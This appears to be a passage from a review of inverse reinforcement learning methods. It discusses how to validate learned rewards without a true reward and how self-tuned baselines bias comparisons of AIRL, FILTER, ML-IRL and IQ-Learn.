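Most real applications have no true reward to compare a learned reward with. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) suggests having experts label a small set of examples, fitting a benchmark reward to the labels, and preferring the IRL reward closest to that benchmark. This avoids training a policy for every candidate reward, but the benchmark is reliable only if the labels are accurate and cover the relevant situations.

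### Who tuned the baselines

Nearly all the comparisons here come from people who were introducing one of the methods. The results for AIRL show how much that can matter. Ni and colleagues (2020), Zeng and colleagues (2022) and Zhang and colleagues (2025) all reported that it performed poorly despite extensive tuning. In the 2026 loop-free comparison, which used different tasks, AIRL was competitive, and its rewards matched the true ones better than IQ-Learn's did.

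In the PIRO tests, Chen and colleagues kept the baselines' original settings but standardised batch sizes and training lengths. Settings chosen for one batch size may not suit another. With a single demonstration, FILTER scored 0.3 on Half-Cheetah, where the expert scored 12,266. Swamy and colleagues had used 25 demonstrations and a different simulator, so the score is weak evidence of how FILTER performs when properly set up.

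Good results for a method in a rival's paper are stronger evidence than good results in its own, because the rival had no reason to favour it. With the same demonstrations, ML-IRL scored higher on Ant and Humanoid in the PIRO paper than in its own, which supports its imitation results. IQ-Learn scored only 1,848 on Humanoid in the PIRO paper, about a third of its original score. These checks are not fully independent of one another, because the PIRO and loop-free papers share three authors. A comparison by researchers who had no method of their own in it and gave every method the same number of tuning runs would be stronger evidence than any of these checks.
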